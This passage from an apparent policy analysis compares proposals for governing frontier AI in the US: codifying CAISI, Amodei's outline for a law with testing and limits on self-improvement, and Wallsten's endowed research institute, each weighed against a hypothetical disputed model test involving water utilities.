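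CAISI still had no founding law in early December. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

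It would also override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

A founding law would change little during the four weeks in the water case. CAISI would still need the developer's consent to test the model, and the NSA would still control the classified threshold. More money could pay for people to repeat the test. If the audits came 26 weeks apart, about 15% of releases would have one in the preceding four weeks, so an audit would help only by chance. The developer might not have to report the result as a safety incident, because the attack happened only in a test. For allies, the June draft offered coalitions to develop standards and share good security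 practice, but these take much longer to arrange than a warning about one model.

Over several years, a law making CAISI permanent would ease the conflict between long-term technical work and short political cycles. Obernolte argued in January that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, and that CAISI's evaluations would give sector regulators a "toolbox" (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). Certifying auditors would make another conflict worse, because CAISI would gain some power over developers while still relying on their goodwill for access to models.

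Supporters of codification disagree about what CAISI should do. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same hearing that it should concentrate on standards, but a centre that worked only on standards would not have tested the model in the water case. OpenAI wants CAISI to be the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the duties listed in OpenAI's plan are actually sequential steps with unstated prerequisites.

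The June draft's limits on state law would also benefit developers. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, opposed the limits because they would restrict states' efforts to keep people safe, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model but opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a pace of development that safety measures can match.

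InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, describes limits on model training proposed by the head of Anthropic. Government agencies or licensed outside firms would run compulsory tests, and risk assessments would cover models that a company trains and uses only internally. The government could block the training or use of a model if its abilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.

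Evaluators inside the company might see the danger to the water system well before the last four weeks. Under Amodei's earlier plan, from September, they would examine the training process as well as finished models, and report incidents (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). They could check the developer's records to see whether the safeguards would have stopped the attack. But without clearances, they could not learn why officials considered six successes in ten too many.

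The power to block a release would also protect the utilities abroad, provided the developer withheld the model everywhere. Foreign governments would not need to see any American secrets, which is an advantage over designs that depend on warning each country in time.

A law would still have to determine who decides when the developer and the testers disagree. Anthropic's own policy framework of June 2026 would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and would have them rated and assigned so that companies could not shop for a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In such a dispute, a second opinion from an assigned evaluator would be more credible than one from a firm the developer had picked. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for developers to publish summaries of their test results, but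 the developer would write the summary and could play down a result it disputed.

Amodei's outline would make evaluators less dependent on what a developer chooses to show them. It would also bring these outsiders much closer to the company's trade secrets, giving the company a reason to limit their access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies are already giving their embedded evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that tests and audits will achieve much unless bad results have consequences.

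Anthropic has an interest in rules that slow its rivals or that it already largely follows. It has also slowed itself, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, but its own experiment with a waiting period lasts only 14 days. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). That draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. A developer with a plausible objection to the water test could probably have released its model under the October draft, but perhaps not under the November outline. The version Anthropic lobbies for next year will be better evidence of its intentions than the essay.

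*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the outline was poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics think it is too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval could give companies an endorsement for continuing dangerously. But the power to block releases also has support outside Anthropic. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked the new Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

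### An endowed research institution

The economist Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, proposes an institution that would not test models. Wallsten (2026) argues in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that governments are designing rules for AI without the concepts they need. He compares the situation to the late 1940s, when nobody had a theory of how to live with nuclear weapons. Researchers at and around the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, then spent about 15 years developing ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

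Wallsten's institution would be based away from political capitals and have about 14 resident scholars. Its budget of about $12 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's, would come from an endowment that donors could not take back. If it spent 4% of the endowment each year, it would need about $300 million to start.

Each feature responds to an earlier failure. Wallsten argues that government bodies are politically fragile and that industry-funded bodies tend to drift towards consensus. Universities can change their priorities, as Oxford did when it closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Wallsten overstates the fragility of government bodies when he writes that the American institute was "dismantled", since CAISI still tests models, but CAISI's loss of directors and control in 2026 supports his general concern.

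During the four weeks of the water case, the institution would probably hear nothing, and it would have no access to the model or power to delay it. It could run the case in advance as an exercise with officials from several countries, to find out whether they agreed on who should decide a disputed result. If the model later caused an accident, its scholars could investigate and publish an account that all sides might accept. They could also study whether developers' safety policies change what the companies do, a question that an institute dependent on those developers may prefer to avoid.

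An endowment reduces the conflict between independence and the need for money, but it cannot remove the founders' influence. Wallsten warns that whoever chooses the first board and research agenda may shape an institution for decades. He runs a think tank and would benefit, at least indirectly, from more money for research like his own. He also acknowledges RAND's faults, including its wide influence without democratic oversight and its misjudgements about the Vietnam War.

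This independence limits the scholars' access to evidence. After an accident at a water company, they could interview engineers and read whatever the developer had published. But if the threshold and the test remained classified, they might never find out whether the testers or the developer had been right.
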